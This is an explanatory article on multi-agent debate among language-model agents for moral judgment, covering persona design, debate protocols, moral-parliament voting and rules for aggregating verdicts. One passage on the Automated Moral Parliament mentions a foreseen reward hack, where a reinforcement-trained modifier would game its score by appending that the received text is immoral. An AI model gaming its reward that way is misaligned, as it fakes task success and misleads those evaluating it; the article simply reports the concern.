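# Multi-agent debate among ethical frameworks for moral judgment

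## What a moral debate among model agents is

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. An agent here is one running instance of a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with its own instructions and turn to speak. In a moral debate, the question is ethical, and the instructions often give each agent a theory of right action or the viewpoint of someone the decision affects. At the end, some rule turns the agents' answers into a single verdict.

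The method started in arithmetic and fact-checking. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave a problem to three copies of the model behind ChatGPT, showed each copy the others' solutions and asked for an updated answer. On sums with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67% of the time and the group 82% after two rounds. A majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work was right 69% of the time. In one word problem, one copy first answered 225 and another 595, and after an exchange both gave the correct answer, 595. Du and colleagues found the copies rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) made the exchange adversarial by having agents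 argue "tit for tat" while a judge model decides the answer.

Researchers then applied the procedure to questions with no agreed answers. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* that most of debate's gains on factual tasks come from majority voting, and that its real use is in fields where better reasoning can in principle defeat any position. Ethics is an obvious candidate, but progress there is much harder to check. Anyone can verify that a copy improves when it changes its answer from 225 to 595, but people disagree about whether an agent improves when it changes its answer from "keep quiet" to "tell her".

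### One dilemma through four stages

Suppose Maria finds out that her close friend Jo's husband is having an affair, and Jo suspects nothing. Should Maria tell her? Conflicts like this are common test material. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a paper on deliberation between model agents, uses model-written dilemmas about family secrets, loyalty to friends and romantic boundaries. The example below uses invented answers to show how a typical system would handle Maria's case.

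The system first assigns each agent a persona, a set of written instructions that gives the agent its ethical theory, stakeholder role or personal profile. The instructions can be a sentence or a whole file. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system that stages debates on medical dilemmas. Each ADEPT persona has a core principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding, a tone, and a list of "forbidden moves", lines of reasoning it should avoid. Maria's panel will have four members, one for each of the ethical frameworks most common in this literature.

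Under utilitarianism, an agent should choose the act that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally, so honesty matters only for its consequences. Maria would therefore have to estimate Jo's distress on hearing the news, the years Jo might otherwise spend deceived, the effect on any children, and the chance that the affair ends by itself.

Deontology holds that people should respect duties and rights even when breaking them would do more good. In Immanuel Kant's version, one should act only on principles that one could will everybody to follow, and never treat a person merely as a means. The deontologist on the panel will check whether silence amounts to deceiving Jo and whether Maria has promised anyone to keep the secret.

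In virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, the right act is what a person of good character would do, someone honest, kind and brave, with the practical sense to know when and how to speak. Its rule is less definite than those of the other two. Telling Jo could be an act of courage or self-righteous gossip, depending on how and why Maria does it.

Care ethics starts from particular relationships and the responsibilities that come with them. An agent should consider what this friend needs from this person, and who will be there for her afterwards. On this view, an impartial calculation that ignores the friendship leaves out what matters most.

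Each agent then receives the dilemma and returns a first verdict with reasons. For example, the utilitarian, the deontologist and the virtue ethicist might all answer that Maria should tell Jo, while the care ethicist answers that she should first give the husband a week to confess.

Then the agents reply to one another under an interaction protocol, which sets who speaks when and who sees what. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared the two common protocols on everyday quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask strangers who was in the wrong. In synchronous debate the agents answer in parallel, and each sees the others' answers only in the next round. In round-robin debate they answer in turn, and each sees what earlier speakers have said in the same round. Both versions stopped when the agents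 agreed, or after four rounds. If the utilitarian opens a round-robin debate with "tell her", the care ethicist reads that before answering, so there is no record of what it would have answered on its own. In synchronous debate, every agent's first-round answer is independent.

The last stage is aggregation, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for consensus. Zohny had the personas cast secret ballots over four fixed policies. Other systems hand the transcript to a judge or use a moral parliament, which gives each theory influence in proportion to the probability that it is correct. If Maria's panel is still split three to one after the last round, the same discussion yields "tell her" under a majority vote and no verdict under a consensus rule, while a judge might well prefer the care ethicist's week of grace as a compromise.

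### Copies, different models, and personas

Papers on "debate" describe groups that differ in a basic respect, namely where the disagreement is supposed to come from.

Du and colleagues mostly used copies of one model with identical instructions. The copies give different first answers because a language model picks its words partly at random. This can be enough for arithmetic, where the copies make different mistakes and one that has gone wrong may still recognise a correct derivation. On Maria's question, the copies share whatever leaning their common training produced, so random differences between their answers don't provide a second point of view.

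Sachdeva and van Nuenen instead put different models together, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (all since superseded), without assigning them moral theories. These groups begin with different views. In the first round, before any exchange, GPT-4.1 cleared the person telling the story in 79% to 85% of the dilemmas, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only about half. The differences come from three companies' training, though, so nobody designed them and they do not line up with any moral theory.

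The third design, Zohny's, runs a single model, OpenAI's o3 in its May 2025 version, under different personas. The experimenter chooses the starting views and can read them in the persona files. But all the personas share the same trained dispositions, and it is an open question how far a page of instructions can override them. Evidence that copies of a model get better at arithmetic by talking to each other does not carry over to the other two designs without a separate argument.

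There is decent evidence that a persona changes the reasons an agent gives. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, told three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B) to apply either Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each theory. Asking for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's by a combined three quarters of a point to a full point, which is a large effect. The result is about reasons, because the scoring deliberately gave no credit for reaching the verdict that the theory favours.

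Different ethical theories can easily reach the same verdict for different reasons. As Xu and Sun point out, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, one because deception uses her merely as a means, the other because the lie would reduce overall welfare. They disagree only in special cases, such as when a lie would save a life. Xu and Sun also measured how the instruction to apply each theory shifts the models' internal activity. Only 5% to 8% of the shift (in squared size) was specific to one theory. Most of the rest was common to both and resembled the effect of asking the models to apply an unspecified ethical framework.

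Work on political debate gives more direct reasons for doubt. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 followed their assigned party affiliations poorly, and their attitude scores clustered tightly regardless of persona. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which a model's inherent social biases overrode the ideological perspectives assigned to it. Giovannelli and Kent, who built a system with selectable ethical, logical and epistemic outlooks, concede that prompting cannot remove the values a model learned in training. None of this work is about moral theories in particular, but the problem probably extends beyond party politics.

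*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that an assigned framework can change a model's verdict. It tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems under ten framings, including utilitarianism, deontology, altruism and familial loyalty, and the framing changed how often the models chose to pull the lever. The set-up favoured finding such an effect, because the models had to answer yes or no "without evasion" and philosophers use trolley problems to bring out disagreements between the theories. On Maria's question, a competent utilitarian or Kantian could argue either way, so it seems more likely that the underlying model determines the verdict and the persona supplies the reasons.

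The detail of the persona also matters. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which presents a discussion system for ethics students, reports that in pilot sessions a simple instruction such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague, convoluted answers. More detailed characters took more distinctive positions. The deontologist, for example, was a philosophy student with a background in political science. Models also may not represent all theories equally well. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tested models on five theories and found that they favored some, including Bentham's act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. A debate panel that includes virtue ethics may therefore represent it poorly.

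### What a moral verdict can be held to

Claiming that a group judges better than a single-model baseline (one model's answer without discussion) requires a measure of "better". *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models published between 2020 and 2025. Three quarters compared the models' answers with a reference standard, usually human judgments. About 41% checked consistency across repeated or similar questions, about half had the models justify their answers, and only ten papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference.

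Agreement with human verdicts is the easiest measure to compute. Ding and colleagues had over 100 million votes from an online trolley game for comparison. In that game, 73% of players would divert the trolley to save five people, killing one, and 57% would give up their life savings to save five. Matching the majority on the second question is weak evidence of good judgment, since 43% of players disagreed. Snoswell and colleagues object on principle that where reasonable people can differ, there may be no single right answer for the votes to approximate.

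Measuring consistency requires no reference answer. A verdict is consistent if it stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as reordering the options. Single models are inconsistent enough to make a good deal of research unreliable. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) cites earlier findings that formatting alone can shift a model's outputs by up to 76 percentage points. It then retests a published claim that reasoning models are more utilitarian, and the claim does not hold up on the trolley dilemma.

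Another measure is the range of considerations an answer brings in, and advocates of debate tend to expect a gain here. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) includes a case close to Maria's, in which a married lawyer has slept with a client and the model must say whether he should tell his wife. The model chose honesty both before and after a debate. The paper describes the later answer as more profound. That is an impression drawn from one example, but it shows how a debate can succeed by this standard without changing the verdict.

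The quality of the reasons is the most demanding standard. For *MOREBENCH*, experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes something a good analysis should contain or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. As a check, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on the same 30 cases. Their average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were statistically indistinguishable. The designers intended this, but it means that a high score does not show whether Maria should speak.

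An agent or panel can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. An agent that answers "tell her" to every question about secrets is perfectly consistent, even if some of those answers are wrong, and a panel can list everything relevant and then weigh it badly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed this experimentally. They trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue dilemmas from classic novels under assigned ethical frameworks, with the model itself judging which of its arguments were better. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it still took the narrator's side in a conflict, whichever party was narrating, in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before.

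A group of models has less room to improve on a single model if that model already reasons well, and researchers disagree about how well leading models reason about morality. *MOREBENCH* found that the moral reasoning of leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was limited and uneven. Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test was unfair because the experts had listed what a good analysis should cover, whereas the models had to write an open-ended analysis. When Zhu and Lazar gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the experts' task, the models' lists captured 84% to 89% of what the experts had listed. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

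The reply is persuasive about coverage but less so about judgment. Models did the rewriting, and on the revised test the very small Gemma 3 4B scores 89.0 against 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the test is probably measuring whether an answer mentions the right things. Zhu and Lazar say that the rubric method cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the considerations listed, and that without human scores on the open-ended task nobody knows what 60% would mean. The coverage result still complicates the case for debate. If one model, asked for a list, can produce most of what a philosopher would raise about Maria and Jo, then a panel should be compared with that list rather than with a single model's offhand answer.

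## A moral parliament of model delegates, and rules for combining verdicts

A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on a complete list of what matters in Maria's case and still disagree about how much each item should count, and nobody has settled which theory is correct. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty. They proposed ways to make decisions under it before language models could argue about ethics, and most systems that combine ethical theories use one of those proposals.

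The obvious proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory's valuation of an option is weighted by the theory's credence, which is the probability that it is correct, and the results are added up. Bostrom (2009) raised two difficulties in *Moral uncertainty*. Many moral theories deny that people should always maximise expected value, and theories that do maximise something may maximise different things. For example, creating a happy person who is less happy than average might raise total happiness by 5 units but lower average happiness by 2. Someone torn between total and average utilitarianism would need a way to convert between those units, which neither theory provides.

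### Delegates who bargain

Bostrom and Toby Ord's alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain over a range of issues and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The egoist delegates mostly get their way, but the utilitarian delegates can trade their votes on everything else for support on the issue they consider most important. Bostrom guesses that this person would donate part of their income to research on existential risks (roughly, threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly.

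The egoists, with 90 of the 100 seats, would have no reason to trade votes under ordinary majority rule. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe, falsely, that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes even a small bloc's votes worth bargaining for. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so a less popular option never wins by chance.

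Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe the parliamentary model in more detail and call this voting method proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may swap votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's deception. They admit that human delegates would see through it in time, but the delegates in a thought experiment know only what the philosopher stipulates. In a parliament of language models, the deception requires a false statement in the prompt. Descriptions of the deception have been public since 2009, so they may well be in a model's training text.

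Newberry and Ord compare the parliament with simpler rules using the example of Kira, a diner who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a duty never to eat pork. Under the rule "my favourite theory", Kira follows the theory to which she gives the most credence, so she eats the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%.

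"My favourite option" picks the option most likely to be permissible, which for Kira is the linguine, at 50%. But it doesn't account for stakes. If only human welfare matters, Kira loses a little pleasure by skipping the pie, while on the other views eating it is a serious wrong. Newberry and Ord think that a parliament and an expected value calculation, which both account for stakes, would probably choose the curry, which is few delegates' favourite but which none strongly opposes.

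### One set of scores, several verdicts

Kira's case has no numbers, so a numerical example is needed to show exactly where the rules give different results. In this example, three theories each score three options from 0 to 10 for choiceworthiness, which is how strong the moral reasons for choosing an option are according to that theory.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
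| Deontological | 0.35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Virtue | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

The "my favourite theory" rule selects A, because the utilitarian theory has the highest credence. If each theory's first choice instead counts as a vote weighted by that theory's credence, C wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Neither rule selects B, although B scores at least 7 under every theory.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness does. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in the theory behind it and adds the results:

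EC(option) = Σ credence(theory) × score(theory, option)

A gets 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.5. B gets 2.8 + 2.45 + 2 = 7.25, and C gets 0 + 3.5 + 2.25 = 5.75.

Under proportional chances voting, delegates who vote for their favourites believe they face a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. The utilitarian delegates value that lottery at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 and B at 7. The deontological delegates value the lottery at 6 and B at 7, and the virtue delegates value the lottery at 6.2 and B at 8. Since all the delegates prefer B to the lottery, they could all agree to vote for B.

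The deal has to be binding, though. If the other delegates keep their word and the utilitarians secretly vote for A, the utilitarians expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 instead of the 7 they would get by keeping theirs. Similarly, the deontologists could raise their expectation from 7 to 8.05, and the virtue delegates theirs from 8 to 8.25. If all of them cheat, they return to the lottery, which they all consider worse than the deal. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals but do not say what enforces them. A software parliament could easily enforce them, for instance by recording the votes automatically once every delegate has accepted a proposal.

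The deception also matters here. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, those for deontology and virtue ethics would see that they hold 60% of the seats together. They would pass C, which gives them 10 and 9, instead of B, which gives them 7 and 8, and the utilitarians would have nothing to offer them on this question.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory, the mathematical study of the deals that rational parties reach, to the parliamentary idea. The field's best-known solution, John Nash's, measures how much each party gains over what it would get without a deal and picks the option with the largest product of gains. With the lottery as the fallback, only B leaves everyone better off, with gains of 3, 1 and 1.8. With C as the fallback, no deal is possible, because the deontological and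 virtue delegates would both lose by moving to B. A parliament's verdict therefore depends on what happens if the talks fail, which the parliament's designer has to choose.

### Fanaticism, and what it costs to avoid it

Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by ten, to 100, 70 and 0, preserves the utilitarian ranking and the relative distances between the options, but expected choiceworthiness becomes 40.5 for A, 32.45 for B and 5.75 for C. A wins, though it scores zero under deontology and almost zero under virtue ethics. A factor of 3.3 would be enough to make A win.

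A theory can dominate in this way even with a very low credence. If the utilitarian credence falls to 1% and the other two theories share the rest in the same proportion as before, A still wins when the utilitarian scores are 220 times the original ones. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under expected choiceworthiness, a tiny credence in that theory could govern a person's whole life.

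Part of the trouble is that moral theories have no common unit. Neither utilitarianism nor Kantian ethics provides a way to tell whether a utilitarian 10 equals a Kantian 10. But fanaticism would remain even with a common unit, because the stakes would still be enormous under some theories.

One remedy is to normalise the scores, usually by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. This cancels the factor of ten, so in the example B wins with 1.90, against 1.56 for C and 1.12 for A, whether the utilitarian scores run to 10 or to 100. However, Newberry and Ord note that normalising can break basic principles of rational choice. Suppose we add an option D that scores −20 on the utilitarian theory and 5 on each of the others. Every theory ranks D below B, so nobody would choose it. But D widens the spread of the utilitarian scores so much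 that the utilitarian gap between B and C shrinks after division, and C now beats B by 1.78 to 1.64.

The parliament offers another remedy. A theory's seats depend only on its credence, so its delegates gain no votes by claiming that every issue is catastrophic. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by ten also doesn't change which options the utilitarian delegates prefer to the lottery. The drawback is that the parliament's choices can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In separate two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. Someone who follows the parliament one decision at a time can therefore end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series.

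Having the parliament make many decisions at once reduces the inconsistency, since delegates can then give way on the decisions they care little about and hold out on those they care a lot about. In the extreme case, the parliament would make all of a person's lifetime decisions together, which no one could work out. Newberry and Ord consider the inconsistency a major defect, but a nearly unavoidable one. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities of huge stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in this way.

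They also claim that parliaments are better at finding compromises. The example partly supports this. Expected choiceworthiness picks B only if the factor applied to the utilitarian scores lies between about 0.46 and 3.3, whereas the delegates prefer B to the lottery at any factor. But the compromise has to be good enough to beat a lottery. Suppose two theories with equal credence score one option 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a middle option 4 and 4. Expected choiceworthiness never selects the middle option. The delegates won't accept it either unless they dislike gambling for its own sake, because a coin toss between the extremes gives each of them an expected score of 5.

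### The Automated Moral Parliament

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes building a parliament out of language models. The moral version, the Automated Moral Parliament, has one delegate each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. The generator writes answers that fit the delegate's theory, the modifier rewrites other delegates' answers, and the evaluator scores any answer from 0 (contrary to the theory) to 1 (fully in line with it).

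A motion starts as a generator's answer to the question. The modifiers then pass the answers around a circle, each rewriting the answer it receives to fit its own theory better while keeping it acceptable to the others. With three delegates, two rounds are enough for every answer to pass through the other two delegates' modifiers.

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people on a desert island who have little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, since everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian modifier changes this to shares in proportion to stated calorie needs, and the virtue modifier adds that the survivors should not lie about their needs. The utilitarian first proposes giving out food according to each person's value to the group, and this becomes food according to what each person needs to be productive, with a moral obligation to donate any extra. Both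 results are reasonable compromises, but a single edit removes the deontologist's equal shares, and the deontologist cannot restore them because the rules bar a delegate from modifying its own proposal.

All three evaluators then score every finished answer, and a simple judge picks the one with the highest weighted total:

S(answer) = w₁s₁(answer) + w₂s₂(answer) + w₃s₃(answer)

Here w is the credence in a theory and s is its evaluator's score. Ouwerx and colleagues introduce their parliament as one whose delegates debate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes. But the procedure they specify has no ballot and no bargaining over votes. Its last step calculates expected choiceworthiness, using scores between 0 and 1 for answers that the delegates have already revised to be closer to one another. It also handles one question at a time, so a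 minority theory cannot concede one issue in return for another. Such trades were how the 10% utilitarian minority in Bostrom's example got some of what it wanted.

The limited range blocks the crude form of fanaticism, since no evaluator can give a score of 100, but it does not give the theories equal influence. In the human-assigned scores that Ouwerx and colleagues used for testing, utilitarian scores range from 0 to 1, while virtue scores range only from 0.6 to 1. If evaluators scored competing answers in the same pattern, virtue ethics would have little effect on which answer won, even with an equal weight.

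Ouwerx and colleagues planned to train the generators and modifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward. A modifier would earn reward for satisfying its own evaluator, for raising the total score, and for producing the leading answer in a round. It would earn the last of these only if its own evaluator's score passed a threshold, to keep it from becoming a "people pleaser" that abandons its theory to win. They also foresaw that a modifier could cheat by keeping the text it received, adding that following that text would be immoral, and then stating its own answer.

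This system was not running in 2023, and Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, without a debate, a modification round or a choice between answers. They showed the August 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers, each with human-assigned scores for the three theories, and then asked for scores on 20 new ones. They measured error as the sum of squared differences from the human scores. Claude's error was 2.98 with the examples and 4.60 without them. Bard's was 3.39 with them and 12.23 without, and ChatGPT's was 3.78 and 10.6. The main reported result is the average reduction in error, 57.3%.

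The gain is weak evidence for a parliament. Ouwerx and colleagues describe the baseline as giving a single value for all three theories, but their published tables list three different scores for each baseline answer. The comparison therefore seems to be between chatbots that had seen 40 examples and chatbots that had not. Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with ethics. The examples may mainly have taught Bard to score the answer rather than the act in question. One test item pairs the question of whether it is okay to lie on a résumé with the answer "No". The human scores for that answer were 0.9, 0.3 and 1. Bard without examples gave 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which would make sense if it was rating the lie. The ten test answers that begin with "No" account for about 85% of Bard's baseline error.

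### Merging theories without an argument

Other systems calculate a combined verdict without any exchange between delegates. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built the first working version of expected choiceworthiness with trained models, following Kyle Bogosian's 2017 proposal. They trained copies of DeBERTa-v3, a language model that classifies text rather than writing it, on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue portions of ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios labelled by crowdworkers.

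The scheme allows for theories that only rank options. Such a theory gives each option a score equal to the number of options it ranks lower minus the number it ranks higher. The method then divides every theory's scores by their standard deviation σ and takes the credence-weighted sum:

EC(option) = Σ credence(theory) × score(theory, option) / σ(theory)

Rankings discard information about how strongly a theory favors one option over another. If all three theories in the worked example could only rank, B would score 0 under each because it is always in the middle, and C would win. Bogosian wanted σ to come from a broad set of typical actions, so that a theory's scores could still reflect that today's decision is unusually important. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and calculated σ from only the options at hand. Their method removes the effect of inflating a theory's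 scores tenfold, but it also makes every decision equally important under every theory.

The combined system was right 82.3% of the time on the part of ETHICS that covers everyday moral judgments, which none of the three models had been trained on. Alone, the utilitarian model scored 76.5%, the deontological model 71.5% and the virtue model 77.1%. Guessing would score 50%. Pooling imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy if their mistakes differ, so the gain does not show that the theories correct one another morally. The utilitarian training data was also only loosely utilitarian, because the crowdworkers judged the well-being of the person in the scenario, not of everyone affected.

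Takeshita and colleagues then asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the system with Delphi, a model trained directly on everyday moral judgments. The combined system's verdicts were acceptable in 14 of 16 cases and Delphi's in 13, which is no real difference. All three students thought neither system would help an expert, and two thought neither would help non-experts, because neither gives reasons. A debate does produce reasons, though it may not improve the verdict.

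*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes AMULED, which borrows the mathematics engineers use to combine readings from several sensors when deciding how far to trust each one. AMULED treats five moral perspectives (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice) as the sensors. Dubey and colleagues prompt GPT-4o-mini to take each perspective in turn and divide a total belief of 1 among the available actions according to how good each would be.

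Their method first measures how far any two perspectives disagree, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is Shannon entropy, which is zero when all belief rests on one action and highest when belief is spread evenly. The divergence is 0 for identical sets of beliefs and 1 bit for sets that share no action. If one perspective gives two actions 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Perspectives that diverge less from the others get more credibility. The method adjusts these credibility weights for how much information each set of beliefs contains, then merges the beliefs with a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. When belief is assigned only to individual actions, the rule multiplies the beliefs for each action and rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

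Multiplication gives agreement a lot of weight. If all five perspectives give an action 0.6 and its only alternative 0.4, the merged belief in it is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 0.88. The calculation treats each perspective as independent evidence, but all five are the same model under different prompts, so part of their agreement comes from shared training and is counted more than once.

Discounting a lone dissenter is also harder to justify in ethics than in engineering. A sensor that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a deontologist who disagrees with four other delegates may be the only one to have noticed that somebody's rights are at stake. Bostrom and Ord designed their parliament to give such a minority some bargaining power, whereas AMULED reduces its weight.

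Dubey and colleagues use the merged beliefs as a reward for training a simulated agent. The agent first learns a practical task. A second round of training then rewards actions that the five perspectives favour and penalises drifting far from what the agent has learned. In one test, a robot crossing an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk should soothe crying babies without waking sleeping ones. In the other, a driver on a five-lane road should rescue trapped grandmothers without hitting other cars.

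In the milk task, AMULED handled the babies almost perfectly, but a reward that the researchers wrote by hand did better. GPT-4o-mini sometimes recommended walking over a sleeping baby it had just identified, because that square was nearer the milk. In the driving task, the hand-written reward produced more rescues but also many collisions and lane changes, and AMULED struck a better balance. AMULED also rescued more grandmothers than an agent trained on simulated human feedback, which came from a program following ethical rules. The fusion method did better than majority voting, averaging and taking the strongest belief on every ethical sub-goal except avoiding lane changes. The researchers chose the sub-goals, and few people would dispute them, so the tests show little about dilemmas on which the theories conflict.

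Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, combine judgments from different models rather than different theories. They took 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" and asked several models to rate how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 1, under each of five moral outlooks. From these ratings, they estimated the probability that the conduct is acceptable for each dilemma and outlook. The method produces a joint answer to questions such as "is this acceptable to a deontologist?" but does not weigh deontology against utilitarianism.

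The calculation assumes a hidden yes-or-no fact about whether the conduct is acceptable. Each model's scores follow one bell curve when the answer is yes and another when it is no, with both curves cut off at 0 and 1. If f₁ and f₀ are the heights of a model's two curves at the score it gave, and p₁ and p₀ are the prior probabilities of yes and no, the collective probability is

γ = p₁ × Π f₁ / (p₁ × Π f₁ + p₀ × Π f₀)

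where Π means multiplying over all the models. The program then re-estimates each model's curves, counting every dilemma as a yes to the degree γ, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In this way it learns what a given score from a given model means. With the values Yuan and colleagues report for a group of four models, a score of 0.5 from GPT-4o-mini makes "unacceptable" about 1.6 times as likely as "acceptable". The same 0.5 from Llama-2-13B tips the balance very slightly the other way.

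The probabilistic method resists noise well. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1. Under simple averaging, its scores agreed with the group's verdict more closely than any real model's did, because they were extreme enough to swing the average. Under the probabilistic method, the fake model had little effect.

Reliability here means agreement with the other models, and no human judgment enters the evaluation. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness. GPT-4o-mini matched the consensus best overall, with agreement scores (F1, out of 100) of 78 to 89 depending on the outlook. Llama-2-13B scored only 37.7 on deontology and 41.6 on utilitarianism. Retraining how that model represents the names of the two theories raised its scores to 59.0 and 49.8. In a group made up only of Llama models, the same retraining made the weakest member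 agree less with the rest, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the lack of any real consensus to learn from. All these models are now several generations old, but the formula's underlying assumption is still a problem. Like AMULED, it multiplies the evidence as if the sources were independent, even though models trained on much the same text are not independent.

### Where the weights come from

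Someone has to choose the credences for a rule that uses them. Takeshita and colleagues drew on a survey of philosophers, in which 32% favoured consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, and gave the three theories equal weight. But a theory's popularity among philosophers is at best indirect evidence that it is correct.

Another suggestion is to make the weights depend on context. Ouwerx and colleagues think that designers could tailor both the membership and the weights of a parliament to the setting. Dubey and colleagues argue that people rarely follow one theory rigidly, and that the mixture varies with the situation and the culture. Care might count for more in collectivist societies, for example, and deontological rules in legalistic settings. They propose that later versions of AMULED adjust the weights accordingly.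 Neither group has tested the idea.

People plausibly do give an ethical theory different weights in different settings, but such weights fit badly with the meaning of credence. If Kantian ethics has a 35% chance of being correct, it has the same chance in a hospital and in a courtroom. A weight that changes between the two must measure something else, perhaps how reliably a model applies the theory to that kind of case, or how widely the people affected accept it. Either could be a good reason to adjust a weight, but expected choiceworthiness would then no longer address uncertainty about which theory is true.

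Adjustable weights also give the designer a lot of control over the verdict. Suppose a designer decides that deontology should count for more in a courtroom and changes the weights in the worked example from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. C then beats B by 7.7 to 7.3, even though each theory's scores for the options are the same as before. Designers who want context-dependent weights would be wise to fix the rule for setting them before they see the options.

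## The ADEPT ethics panels on ventilator triage

A designer can also influence a verdict by choosing who is on the panel. If each member has one vote, leaving out the Kantian has much the same effect as setting the credence in Kantian ethics to zero, and it also means the other members don't read the Kantian's arguments. Zohny's ADEPT study of May 2025 tested the effect of this choice by staging a debate on a medical dilemma among six personas, then repeating it with two of them replaced.

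The persona files are plain text that people can read and edit. Each file contains the persona's core principle, questions, decision criteria and forbidden moves. A Kantian's forbidden moves might include defending a harm to one patient by pointing to the benefit to others. The files also contain reading lists, according to Zohny's explanation of the study for general readers in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*.

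All the personas ran on o3 at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, while at 0.7 the same prompt can produce noticeably different answers.

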